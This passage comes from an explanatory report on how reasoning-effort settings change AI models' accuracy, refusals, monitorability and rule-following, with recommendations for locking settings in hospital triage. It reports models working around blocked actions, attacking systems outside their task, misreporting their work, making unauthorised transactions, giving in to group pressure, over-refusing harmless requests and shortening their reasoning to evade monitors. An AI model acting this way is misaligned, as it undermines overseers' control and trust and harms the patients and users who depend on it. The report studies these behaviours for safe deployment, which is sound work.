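Qu et al. conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite equal, since the questions a model got wrong at first were probably harder. The starting point also favours their conclusion. It was a group that disagreed, in which three of the six colleagues gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. This already gave the models some help towards the right answer, so a group unanimously giving that answer had less to add.

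The models behind these averages also differed widely. When all six colleagues were wrong, Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5% of its right answers and Gemma 2 9B only 18.4%. But Gemma also corrected just 5.0% of its wrong answers when all six colleagues were right, so a model that rarely changes its answers isn't necessarily better at judging when it should.

Asking the models to reconsider mostly returned them to their first answers, without improving their judgement. After the colleagues' messages, the researchers asked each model to think about the whole conversation and revise its answer if necessary. This reduced the share of right answers lost to a wrong group from 63.9% to 41.2%, but it also reduced the share of wrong answers corrected by a right group from 52.7% to 33.4%.

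Whether reconsidering helps depends on how often the people disagreeing with the model are right. Suppose a model is right first time on 80% of questions and faces a unanimous group that is also right 80% of the time, independently of the model. At the rates above, reconsidering would stop the model from abandoning a right answer on about 3.6 of every 100 questions, but it would also stop the model from accepting a valid correction on about 3.1. If the group were right 95% of the time, those figures would be 0.9 and 3.7. A clinic might therefore want the model to reconsider when a worried patient disputes an answer, but not when several experienced nurses have agreed on a correction.

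Neither study varied the effort setting, and these small models weren't trained to reason at length. The negotiation results for Claude Opus 5.5 are a reason not to assume that higher effort makes a model firmer, but a negotiation has no single correct answer for the model to defend.

A clinic can test how much pressure changes its own model's answers by asking a set of questions, repeating them without comment, and then challenging the original answers with a neutral phrase. If 4% of right answers change when the clinic repeats the question and 15% change after the challenge, pressure accounts for roughly 11 points and ordinary variation for the rest. The clinic should do the same with the wrong answers, since a model that never changes its answers would also keep a wrong one after a nurse pointed out the mistake.

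## Does less reasoning weaken safety behaviour?

Lowering reasoning effort may change a model's safety behaviour as well as its accuracy. A clinic's assistant, for example, should refuse harmful requests and recognise messages that describe an emergency. It should also run every check in its instructions, keep to its task, and leave a record people can use to trace errors. A test that compares effort levels by scoring only final answers would miss most changes in these behaviours.

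### Recognising a harmful purpose

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested whether 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, would help with a harmful aim that they had to infer from a text. On average, the models avoided carrying out the aim at least 95% of the time when the text stated it outright, but between 42% and 55% of the time, depending on the text's length, when they had to infer it. Three of the models nearly always worked out harmless aims presented in the same way, so poor comprehension probably doesn't explain the drop.

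The researchers then ran gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models, at each of its effort levels. The table shows the share of safe responses when the model had to infer the aim.

| Amount of surrounding text | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |
| Across context lengths | 27.0% | 64.6% | 80.4% |

With no surrounding text, medium effort provided almost all of the safety gain. With the longest texts, more than a third of responses were still unsafe at high effort. Going from medium to high effort more than doubled the length of the reasoning.

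Reasoning traces from the smaller gpt-oss-20b suggest why higher effort made its responses safer. On texts of 16,000 tokens, the share of safe responses rose from 7% at low effort to 76% at high effort. The average length of its reasoning rose from 311 to 3,884 characters, and the share of cases in which it failed to recognise the harmful aim fell from 72.7% to 13.0%. Cases in which it gave a warning but helped anyway fell less, from 20.3% to 10.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came with better recognition of harm, although Fu and colleagues note that the traces can't prove that recognition was the only cause.

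Their measure is lenient because it counts a response as safe unless it completely fulfils the harmful aim. In one published example, gpt-oss-20b at medium effort explained much of a harmful procedure and added a warning about responsible use. That response counted as safe, so outright refusals were probably rarer than the figures suggest.

An added instruction to consider whether the combined information could cause harm also raised the share of safe responses, from 68% to 97% for gpt-oss-20b and from 78% to 99% for GPT-5.2. Refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects rose too, from 4.7% to 11.7% for gpt-oss-20b and from 2.3% to 13.3% for GPT-5.2. Both models ran at their default settings, so a deployer that needs low effort for speed would have to test whether the instruction works as well at that setting.

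The model may also need to combine several facts to recognise danger in a clinic's messages. A question about how many tablets a person can safely take looks routine until the model connects it with last month's note about suicidal thoughts. Fu and colleagues tested refusals rather than triage, but their results give the clinic a reason to include such messages when it tests the model at different effort levels.

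### A decision made before the reasoning

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* They gave 2,500 harmful requests and several thousand harmless ones to four open-weight models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning. They then trained a probe, similar to those Boppana and colleagues used, to predict whether a model would refuse, using only its internal activity at the first token of the reasoning trace.

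The probe correctly predicted which of two requests the model would refuse and which it would answer 84 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe given only the first word did little better than guessing. The signal was weak through most of the request and rose sharply near the end.

The researchers also cut the reasoning traces at several points and generated eight final responses from each cut. They measured how much those responses disagreed:

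variance = 4q(1 − q)

Here q is the share of responses that refused. The variance is 0 if all eight responses agree and 1 if they split evenly. Once the models had written a fifth of their reasoning, the variance was below 0.2 on average. For comparison, a split of 95 to 5 would give 0.19. Making the models reason past their usual stopping point didn't change this pattern.

Ri and colleagues compared 32 responses to each request with thinking on and 32 with it off. The majority decision to comply or refuse stayed the same for 70 to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the kind of request. Where it changed, no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. With thinking on, gpt-oss-20b tended to refuse more of both kinds, while the other three models tended to comply more with both.

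Some traces looked as if the model was weighing the decision. In 15 to 34% of them, the text switched at least once between leaning towards refusing and leaning towards helping. But 71 to 92% of these switches had no statistically significant effect on the final response. Much of this apparent deliberation may therefore have been rationalization.

Forcing models to reconsider did no better. One method the researchers tested interrupts the reasoning at intervals and makes the model reflect on safety. With Phi-4-Reasoning, it reduced compliance with harmful requests from 47.3% to 32.7% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 38.5% to 70.6%, which shows that the model became more cautious about everything instead of better at recognising harm. The method had almost no effect on Qwen3-8B. The requests were deliberately difficult, so these rates would be much lower in ordinary use.

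### Do the two results conflict?

In both studies, gpt-oss-20b refused more harmful requests when it reasoned more, but the size of the effect differed. Fu and colleagues found that the refusal rate rose by 69 percentage points between low and high effort, while Ri and colleagues found that turning thinking on changed the majority decision for at most 30% of requests.

The requests probably explain much of the difference. A model can recognise a plainly harmful request by the time it finishes reading it. Fu and colleagues' models had to infer the aim first, which took more reasoning. Boppana and colleagues found a similar contrast between easy questions, where the model settled on an answer early, and hard ones. But Ri and colleagues also chose requests that models found difficult, so this explanation isn't certain.

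The amount of reasoning matters too. In Fu and colleagues' test, a fifth of gpt-oss-20b's average high-effort trace was about 780 characters, more than twice the length of its entire low-effort trace. Even if the model settled its decision in the first fifth of a long trace, a short trace might end before reaching that point.

Third, the effort label itself may change whether the model refuses. The gpt-oss models receive the label before they start reasoning, so it could make them more cautious from the first token. Effort would then affect refusals even if the extra reasoning contributed little. Researchers could test this by running Ri and colleagues' probe on Fu and colleagues' requests at each effort level, which neither study did.

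The results are therefore compatible, but Ri and colleagues' findings make the gain from higher effort harder to interpret. Fu and colleagues compared effort levels only on requests with harmful aims, so part of the gain may come from a general tendency to refuse. Suppose a clinic receives 10,000 messages, of which 20 seek something harmful. If higher effort raises refusals from 60% to 80% for the harmful messages and from 1% to 3% for the rest, the model will refuse 4 more harmful messages and about 200 more harmless ones. The clinic needs both numbers to judge whether higher effort is worthwhile.

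Longer reasoning also doesn't reliably protect a model against deliberate attacks. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) found that raising gpt-oss's reasoning effort from low to high did not make it more resistant, and *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) describes conflicting results from other studies.

### Skipped searches and checks

Anthropic warns deployers that Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip searches and checks at low effort, but gives no figures for how often this happens. This matters for safety because an assistant that refuses every harmful request can still injure a patient by leaving out a routine step. Anthropic recommends running Haiku 5.5 at high effort for work that requires strict instruction following. It also advises deployers who run Claude Opus 4.7 at low effort to provide an explicit checklist for tasks with several parts.

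Small skip rates add up over a long task. Suppose a medication assistant has to make five lookups and, at low effort, independently skips each one 2% of the time. It will miss at least one lookup in 9.6% of cases. If higher effort cuts the skip rate to 0.5% per lookup, it will still miss at least one in 2.5% of cases.

Higher effort doesn't ensure that a model thinks about the results its tools return. According to Anthropic, Claude can skip thinking at any effort level when a request contains only a tool result. An assistant running at max effort could look up a patient's kidney function, receive an abnormal value and continue without any written reasoning about it.

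At low effort, Claude also tends to act without announcing its plan and to confirm completed work briefly, which can make it harder for a nurse who is watching to notice a missing step.

A clinic can measure skipped lookups more easily than wrong answers, because the software logs each lookup. Clinicians don't have to label the right answers, so the clinic can compare effort levels on thousands of past messages instead of 200, which makes rare omissions much easier to find. The log won't show whether the model used a lookup's result correctly, or whether it skipped a check that required only reasoning.

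### Actions nobody asked for

High effort brings a different risk, because a model that keeps working may do more than its user wanted. Anthropic reports that at lower effort, Claude Opus 4.7 does only what the user asked. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol looked online for existing answers far more often at xhigh effort than at low.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for three tests of whether models respect restrictions. In the first, another model had blocked an action as unsafe. In the second, the model met an obstacle such as an access error or a content restriction. The third used very difficult hacking exercises in which the model could cheat by attacking a system outside the assigned task. OpenAI ran all three at maximum effort.

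| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around the blocked action | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around the obstacle | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked the system outside its task | 55.4% | 0% |

Also at maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra. When its search tool wasn't working, it failed ten times as often as Astra to say so.

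OpenAI chose situations likely to provoke bad behaviour and turned off its usual safeguards, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Both models ran at max effort, so the table shows a difference between models but not whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have behaved better at low effort. It does show that max effort doesn't guarantee safe behaviour, since a rule requiring it for safety would have allowed a model that worked around obstacles in almost two thirds of these runs.

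Clear instructions seem to greatly reduce unauthorised actions. OpenAI reports that in simulated office work, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests, but in only 7.4% when a policy told it when to ask for approval. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra on simulated hacking exercises. Astra attacked outside systems in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The effort level isn't stated for either set of tests, but deployers can write such instructions at any effort level.

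Higher effort may also make safety tests less informative. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning included statements that the model was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at xhigh effort and 50.6% at max. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would with real users. Apollo therefore considers Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence of how the model behaves outside tests. The difference between the two levels may be partly due to length, since a longer trace has more room for such statements. At lower effort, a model might suspect a test without writing that down.

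OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had reported factual errors, and that the improvement was particularly large at very low reasoning settings. A clinic that compared the two models only at maximum effort would underestimate how much switching models could reduce errors at low effort.

### What a monitor can read

Monitorability is how well a person or program watching a model can detect misbehaviour. OpenAI distinguishes monitors that read the model's reasoning, those that read its outputs and actions, and those that read everything. In an earlier study with 13 evaluations in 24 environments, OpenAI found that monitoring the reasoning was far more effective than monitoring outputs alone. Lower effort usually gives the monitor less reasoning to read, and turning reasoning off leaves only outputs and actions.

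Some kinds of harm can be detected from a model's actions alone. If an assistant deletes a patient's record, the deletion appears in the log. But if it checks a prescription poorly, the log may look the same whether the model made an honest mistake or underperformed deliberately. Reading the model's reasoning can sometimes show which happened.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra is substantially less monitorable than earlier models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's description of "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Shorter output alone doesn't explain the gap, because it appears at most lengths. A deployer therefore can't assume that raising Astra's effort will make it as easy to monitor as GPT-5.6 Sol.

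Shorter reasoning can still make a model harder to monitor. In one OpenAI evaluation, telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could make it shorten that reasoning disproportionately, which occasionally let it escape detection. Astra can also do far more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold.

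OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says this suggests the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. On harder tasks, the model would still have to write out something a monitor could read. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it shows what Astra can do more than what it tends to do.

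OpenAI has no current plans to let deployers turn off Astra's reasoning. It mentions this while discussing monitoring, which suggests that keeping reasoning on has a safety benefit, though OpenAI doesn't give that as its reason.

This benefit strengthens the case for a minimum effort level set by the provider. Deployers usually can't read the full reasoning trace, so they depend partly on the provider's monitor. OpenAI, for example, runs one on all external use of Astra that involves tools. A deployer that lowers effort saves tokens but may leave the monitor with less evidence.

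But a floor may become less useful over time. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that the company's ability to rely on monitoring reasoning is "progressively diminishing." Longer traces can also mislead a monitor. In Ri and colleagues' study, 73 to 77% of the switches between refusing and helping came when the outcome was already almost certain, so a monitor could easily mistake them for real indecision.

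Counting a monitor's warnings can also mislead deployers who are comparing effort levels. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own staff's coding tasks and found 34 serious flags for Astra, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It looked for misbehaviour in the models' reasoning, where Astra is less likely to reveal it, so the monitor may have missed more of Astra's. Similarly, if a clinic lowers effort, warnings might fall only because the model writes less. The clinic should therefore also count problems it can detect without the trace, such as skipped lookups and records changed without permission.

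## Which settings to lock in safety-critical uses

A hospital deciding who may change its model's settings has to follow the law as well as the evidence. The main rules are the European Union's AI Act and the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) guidance for medical device makers. Both cover accuracy, testing and product changes. Neither the Act nor the FDA's guidance on planned changes mentions effort settings, so applying them to those settings is an inference.

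### Duties under the EU AI Act

The Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices (Annex I), and AI for listed purposes, such as emergency patient triage (Annex III).

In the Act, "provider" means the maker of a finished AI system. For a triage product, the provider is usually the manufacturer that sells it to hospitals, not the company that trained the model inside it. The hospital is the deployer.

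Under Article 15, a high-risk system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout its life. Under Article 13, the manufacturer must supply instructions for use that include the accuracy it found in testing, any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy, and any later changes it has planned.

A single accuracy figure can't describe a triage assistant that hospitals can run at five effort levels. A hospital's use of a lower level is a foreseeable circumstance that could affect accuracy. The instructions should therefore name the effort level and model version used to measure accuracy, and list any other levels the manufacturer tested.

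The hospital would also have to follow instructions like these, because Article 26 requires deployers to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to do so. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces this duty from the text as amended to July 2026. A manufacturer could therefore lock the effort level by writing "use only at high effort", and the hospital would have to stop its staff from lowering it. This duty doesn't limit the effort level if the instructions don't mention it.

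A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Recital 128, an explanatory passage reproduced by the German consultancy DATUREX, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. It exempts changes in a system that keeps learning after release if the manufacturer planned them and the original assessment covered them. By the same logic, switching between effort levels that the assessment covered shouldn't count as a substantial modification. Moving to an untested level might count if accuracy falls below what the manufacturer declared.

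A hospital that makes such a change could take on the manufacturer's duties. According to Agent Liability EU's summary of Article 25, deployers become providers if they substantially modify or rebrand a system. They also become providers if they give an ordinary AI system a high-risk purpose. The definition of a provider in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* covers anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name. A hospital that builds a triage assistant on a general-purpose model would therefore probably have to choose the effort level, test it and write the instructions itself.

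These high-risk duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. An emergency triage assistant that is also a medical device falls under both annexes, so the earlier date presumably applies.

Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption gives manufacturers a reason to leave an old configuration unchanged. If replacing the model counts as a significant change, a manufacturer could avoid the new duties by keeping an older model, even if it misses more emergencies.

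Medical devices may also end up under different rules. According to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025), the Commission proposed in December 2025 to move them to Section B of Annex I, where most of the AI Act's duties don't apply directly. The July regulation moved machinery to that section but left medical devices in Section A. It also lets the Commission limit some of the Act's duties where device law already gives equal protection.

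### Planned changes under US device rules

In the United States, a manufacturer may need to apply to the FDA again when it changes a medical device. A predetermined change control plan lets it get some changes approved in advance. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each one. The plan describes the changes and how the manufacturer will test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. According to RAPS (2024), a professional society for regulatory specialists, the FDA added a section on version control when it finalised the guidance in December 2024.

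Effort settings seem well suited to such a plan. A manufacturer with approval for high effort could ask to use medium too, on condition that medium misses no more emergencies than high does on a fixed set of cases. If medium passed, the manufacturer could switch without a new application. A move to low effort would fall outside the plan and might need a new application.

The FDA's wider guidance on AI-enabled software is less settled. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a draft that recommends managing risks over a product's whole life. An FDA agenda puts the final version on its "B-list" of planned guidance.

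In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA describes it as neither draft nor final guidance, so manufacturers don't have to follow it.

The FDA discussion paper's most relevant proposal is to evaluate the finished product "as configured and intended to be deployed for real-world use" instead of testing only the underlying model. The quotation appears in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a detailed summary by Innolitics, a firm that helps manufacturers get devices cleared. The effort setting is part of the configuration, so a manufacturer that tested its device at max effort and sold it at medium would presumably not meet this standard.

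Innolitics lists ten areas the FDA proposes to test. None names effort, but several cover behaviour that effort can change:

- whether the device recognises danger and escalates it, without sending too many people to emergency care
- whether it gives the same answer in repeated runs and when the wording changes
- whether it notices errors from its tools and waits for a person before taking irreversible actions

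The paper also proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks as high-risk even though the device only gives information. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't lower the rank.

Manufacturers also depend on model companies, which can change a model without being asked. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA suggests that a model company could describe its model in a voluntary, confidential file, which manufacturers could cite in their applications. The file could include a commitment to announce updates. The commitment should cover changes to effort levels as well as new models, because a model company can change how much reasoning a level produces without renaming it. Applied Clinical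 Trials (2026) notes that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that manufacturers would still have to show that their devices are safe and effective.

### The settings one by one

The table lists recommendations for each setting in a use such as hospital triage. They are inferences from the evidence and rules above, since no regulator has published such a list. "Tested" means tested on cases from the hospital or the manufacturer, with every other setting at the value it will have in use.

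| Setting | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and effort level | Lock as a pair | The same level can produce different amounts of reasoning on different models |
| Minimum effort | Lock at the lowest level that passed the safety test | Lower levels may skip lookups or miss dangers |
| Effort above the minimum | Allow tested levels | More effort can add delay and false alarms |
| Thinking on or off | Lock as tested | Turning it off can change answers and leaves monitors less to read |
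| Token limit | Lock well above the longest response in testing | A low limit cuts answers off |
| Response to a reached limit | Lock: send the case to a clinician | Software could mistake a missing answer for a routine case |
| Cues ordering a second look | Allow tested wordings | Wording affects how many answers the model corrects and spoils |
| Second answer replacing the first | Lock: it may raise urgency, but only a clinician may lower it | A wrong downgrade could be fatal |
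| Effort changes by end users | Block for patients; allow staff to choose tested levels | Neither can see from one answer what a lower level would miss |
| Clinicians overruling the answer | Leave free | The clinician may know something the model doesn't |
| Effort for appointment letters and similar office work | Leave free | Staff can easily spot and correct mistakes |
| Logging | Lock on | Without a log, nobody can trace an error to a setting |

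To lock a model and effort level together, the software has to specify both in every request, and the hospital has to confirm that the provider receives them unchanged.

Some models now offer thinking settings other than on and off. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has a "between_tools" mode, in which it responds without thinking first. Anthropic accepts this mode only up to high effort and returns an error if a request changes the effort level during the conversation. That error would lock the effort level, but the hospital would lose the reasoning before the first response. The hospital should choose this mode only if its own tests support it.

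A suitable token limit is often far larger than the visible answer suggests, because it also has to cover the model's reasoning. A triage answer, for example, may be a single word. Anthropic counts thinking towards the limit even when it doesn't return the text, and suggests starting at 64,000 tokens for Claude Opus 5 at xhigh or max.

Even with a generous limit, some responses will be cut off. In the maternal-health test by Adewuyi and colleagues, most of the unfinished traces already contained a diagnosis, so software could have recovered it. In triage, a case that uses up a generous limit is unusual enough for a person to look at. The software should label it "unfinished" and put it near the top of the nurse's queue, and should do the same after a timeout or a lost connection.

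The hospital has to decide separately whether to order second looks, which depends on the break-even rule, and what to do when the second answer differs from the first. If second answers could only raise urgency, false alarms would build up, and the FDA's paper counts excessive escalation as a harm. A clinician therefore needs a quick way to lower a message's urgency category after reading it.

Patients' wording can also shorten the model's reasoning. The hospital can add phrases such as "answer directly without deliberating" to some of its test emergencies and check that the model still recognises those emergencies.

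The log should record the model version, the effort level, the number of tokens used and whether the response reached the limit. It should also record each pass's answer, the lookups the software ran, and any change a clinician made. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. An investigation into a missed cancer might start later than that, so a hospital may want to keep them longer.

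### Why "lock at maximum" doesn't follow

The reason to lock the effort setting is to keep the system in the configuration that passed its tests. Max is therefore not necessarily the cautious choice, even if reasoning usually helps. A hospital that has tested only high effort has no more evidence about max than about low.

More effort can also do harm. In *RT-Safe*, the highest effort level led to more collisions than the default. Higher effort makes some models refuse more harmful requests, but part of that gain may come from general caution. In triage, that caution would mean more false alarms, leaving nurses less time for real emergencies.

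Anthropic reserves max effort for measuring the most a model can do and for rare tasks where time and tokens don't matter, not for important work in general. It reports that gains above high effort on Claude Fable 5.2 are uneven across tasks. On Claude Opus 4.7, max can lead to overthinking in some tasks that need structured output. Sorting messages into three categories might be such a task, so a hospital should test for overthinking before choosing max.

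A rule requiring max effort could keep a worse model in use. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 at its lower effort levels often outperforms earlier models at xhigh. Suppose an old model at max misses 8 emergencies in 1,000, and a new one at medium misses 3. If the new model is too slow at max for live triage, a hospital bound by the rule would have to keep the old one and miss 5 more emergencies in every 1,000. A rule that instead limited missed emergencies would let the hospital switch.

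The hospital should still lock the setting at max if the model misses fewer emergencies at max in the hospital's own test and patients can safely wait for the answer.

### The case for leaving room to adjust

Opponents of strict locks argue that delay can injure patients too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a framework "poorly calibrated, in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber represents device manufacturers and model companies, which would gain from lighter rules. But its point applies when a hospital finds that its assistant misses sepsis in elderly patients at the locked level. If a higher level catches those cases, a long approval process for the change would leave patients at risk.

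Hospitals also can't foresee every condition. During a flu outbreak or a partial outage, the provider may respond so slowly that high effort becomes unusable. Staff who can't lower the setting would have to read every message themselves, and some patients might wait for hours. A lock on the model version can't last forever either, because providers retire old models.

Innolitics argues more broadly against relying on tests done before release. These tests cover one model version and one group of patients, months before the product goes on sale, while monitoring in use can find failures nobody predicted. In its paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics has argued for this trade since 2024, and it sells the engineering and regulatory work involved.

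Monitoring works well for errors that are common and easy to reverse. It works less well for missed emergencies, because the hospital finds them only after a patient has been harmed, and may never find them at all. For example, a patient told that their chest pain is routine may go to a different hospital or die at home.

EU law offers only limited support for a hospital's freedom to choose how much the model reconsiders. Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* includes a clause protecting the deployer's freedom to organise its resources when carrying out human oversight. That would help a hospital that wants to decide which nurses review the model's answers, but probably not one that wants to set reconsideration below the level in the instructions.

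Most of these objections are reasons to make locks quick to change, not to allow untested settings. A hospital can test several levels in advance and let a named clinician switch between those that passed. It can also approve a lower level as a fallback for outages, or plan for extra nurses if no lower level passes. The FDA's change plans give manufacturers a similar option. The agency's approach may still change, since its discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

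### Testing a hospital triage assistant

Suppose a hospital receives 100,000 messages a year from patients, of which 2,000 describe emergencies. It wants an assistant to mark each message "emergency", "today" or "routine". To choose an effort level, it collects 300 past emergencies, about two months' worth, and 1,000 other messages. Clinicians decide the right category for each message using what later happened to the patient, but the assistant is given only what was known when the message arrived.

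The hospital runs the same cases at every level, with the same model version, prompt, tools and token limit. A missed emergency is one that the assistant puts in a lower category, and a false alarm is any other message that it marks "emergency". The results below are invented:

| Effort | Missed emergencies (of 300) | Highest plausible miss rate | False alarms (of 1,000) | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
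| low | 6 | 3.9% | 40 | 4 seconds |
| medium | 1 | 1.6% | 45 | 9 seconds |
| high | 0 | 1.0% | 50 | 20 seconds |
| xhigh | 0 | 1.0% | 70 | 45 seconds |
| max | 0 | 1.0% | 85 | 90 seconds |

If the hospital added the two kinds of error together, low and medium effort would tie for best with 46 errors each, and high would have 50. Low effort would look like a good choice even though it missed six emergencies, so the hospital has to count missed emergencies separately.

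The third column shows how bad the true miss rate could be, given the result. If the assistant misses a share *p* of all emergencies, the chance that it catches all *n* in a test is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, this is about 5%. An assistant that misses 1 emergency in 100 would therefore still get a perfect score about once in 20 tests. By the usual 95% standard, a perfect score rules out only miss rates above about 1%. Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three:

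highest plausible rate after no misses ≈ 3 / n

At 2,000 emergencies a year, a miss rate of 1% would mean 20 missed patients. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require testing 3,000 emergencies without a miss, a year and a half of this hospital's cases. Running the same 300 messages ten times wouldn't be enough, because the rule requires separate cases. Ten similar hospitals could reach 3,000 by pooling 300 each. According to Innolitics, the FDA is considering shared tests, which could make pooling easier.

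The test doesn't show whether high, xhigh or max misses the fewest emergencies. But if the false-alarm rates hold for the other 98,000 messages, max would raise about 8,330 false alarms a year and high about 4,900. High is also faster, so it is the best choice on these results. Medium missed one emergency, which doesn't prove that it is worse, but the hospital would need a larger test before accepting it as a fallback.

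Choosing the best of several levels makes it more likely that luck decided the result. If all five levels had a true miss rate of 1% on emergencies, and their misses were independent, at least one level would get a perfect score about 22% of the time. Levels of the same model tend to fail on the same messages, so the actual chance is probably lower. The hospital should still test high effort on a fresh set of emergencies before locking it.

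Once the assistant is in use, the hospital can run every message through it twice at high effort, keeping each run's answer out of the other's input. If the two categories differ, the message goes to a clinician, and the more urgent category applies until the clinician has read it. If 3% of messages produce a disagreement, clinicians will read about eight extra messages a day.

Running the model twice and sending disagreements to a clinician catches only some of the misses. Suppose that in 1,000 emergencies there are 5 the model always misses and 10 it misses half the time. A single pass misses 10 on average. With two passes, both miss the first 5 and, on average, 2.5 of the other 10, so 7.5 emergencies are still missed. The passes disagree on another 5 on average, and those go to a clinician.

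The hospital can look for emergencies that both passes missed by checking which patients were admitted within two days of a message marked "routine". This would usually find more misses than reading a random sample of messages, but it would not catch patients who went elsewhere. The hospital can then add the missed messages to its test set and write software rules for any pattern they share, such as a rule that sends every message mentioning fainting to a nurse.

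Whenever the model changes, the hospital should test every effort level again. It can keep using the old model while the new one processes live messages in the background, with its answers hidden from staff. The FDA's paper lists this method, called shadow deployment, as one way to confirm that a device works. At 2,000 emergencies a year, eight weeks of shadow deployment would provide about 300 new emergencies for testing.

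A provider may change its model without notice. In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether repeating a test every night would be enough to catch such changes. Suppose the hospital reruns 100 emergencies each night. If a change raised the miss rate to 2%, a night's run would show at least one miss about 87% of the time. But a model that misses only 0.2% would also show a miss on about 18% of nights. One miss should therefore prompt a rerun and a closer look. If the model misses several emergencies at once, the hospital should send all messages to nurses until it knows what changed.
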